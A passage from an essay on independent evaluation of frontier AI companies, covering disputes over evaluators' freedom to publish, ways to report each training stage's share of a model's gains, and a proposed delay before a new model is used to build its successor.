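Comparisons between companies may be harder still. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, in talks, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve whole reports. One measure under discussion would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but no evaluator could then check both companies' current records to see whether the two used "pretraining" to mean the same thing. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and experts told Reuters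 they were concerned about independence.

Evaluators could publish how much each stage of training contributed to a model's gain without revealing the methods. If they reported that pretraining supplied between a third and a half of the gain, rivals would learn where to spend money but not which methods to use. Congress could also subpoena Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Zvi supports the idea and thinks Congress should want to see the full METR report.

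Kaplan proposed, as a safety measure, that a company wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. The wait would also produce evidence about AI's share of the credit. Researchers would work with the previous model during the wait, and evaluators could compare the pace of research before and after the new one arrived. The comparison would be imperfect, because staff might save up work for the better model and other things would change in the meantime. The company could reduce these problems by giving the new model to some randomly chosen research teams first.
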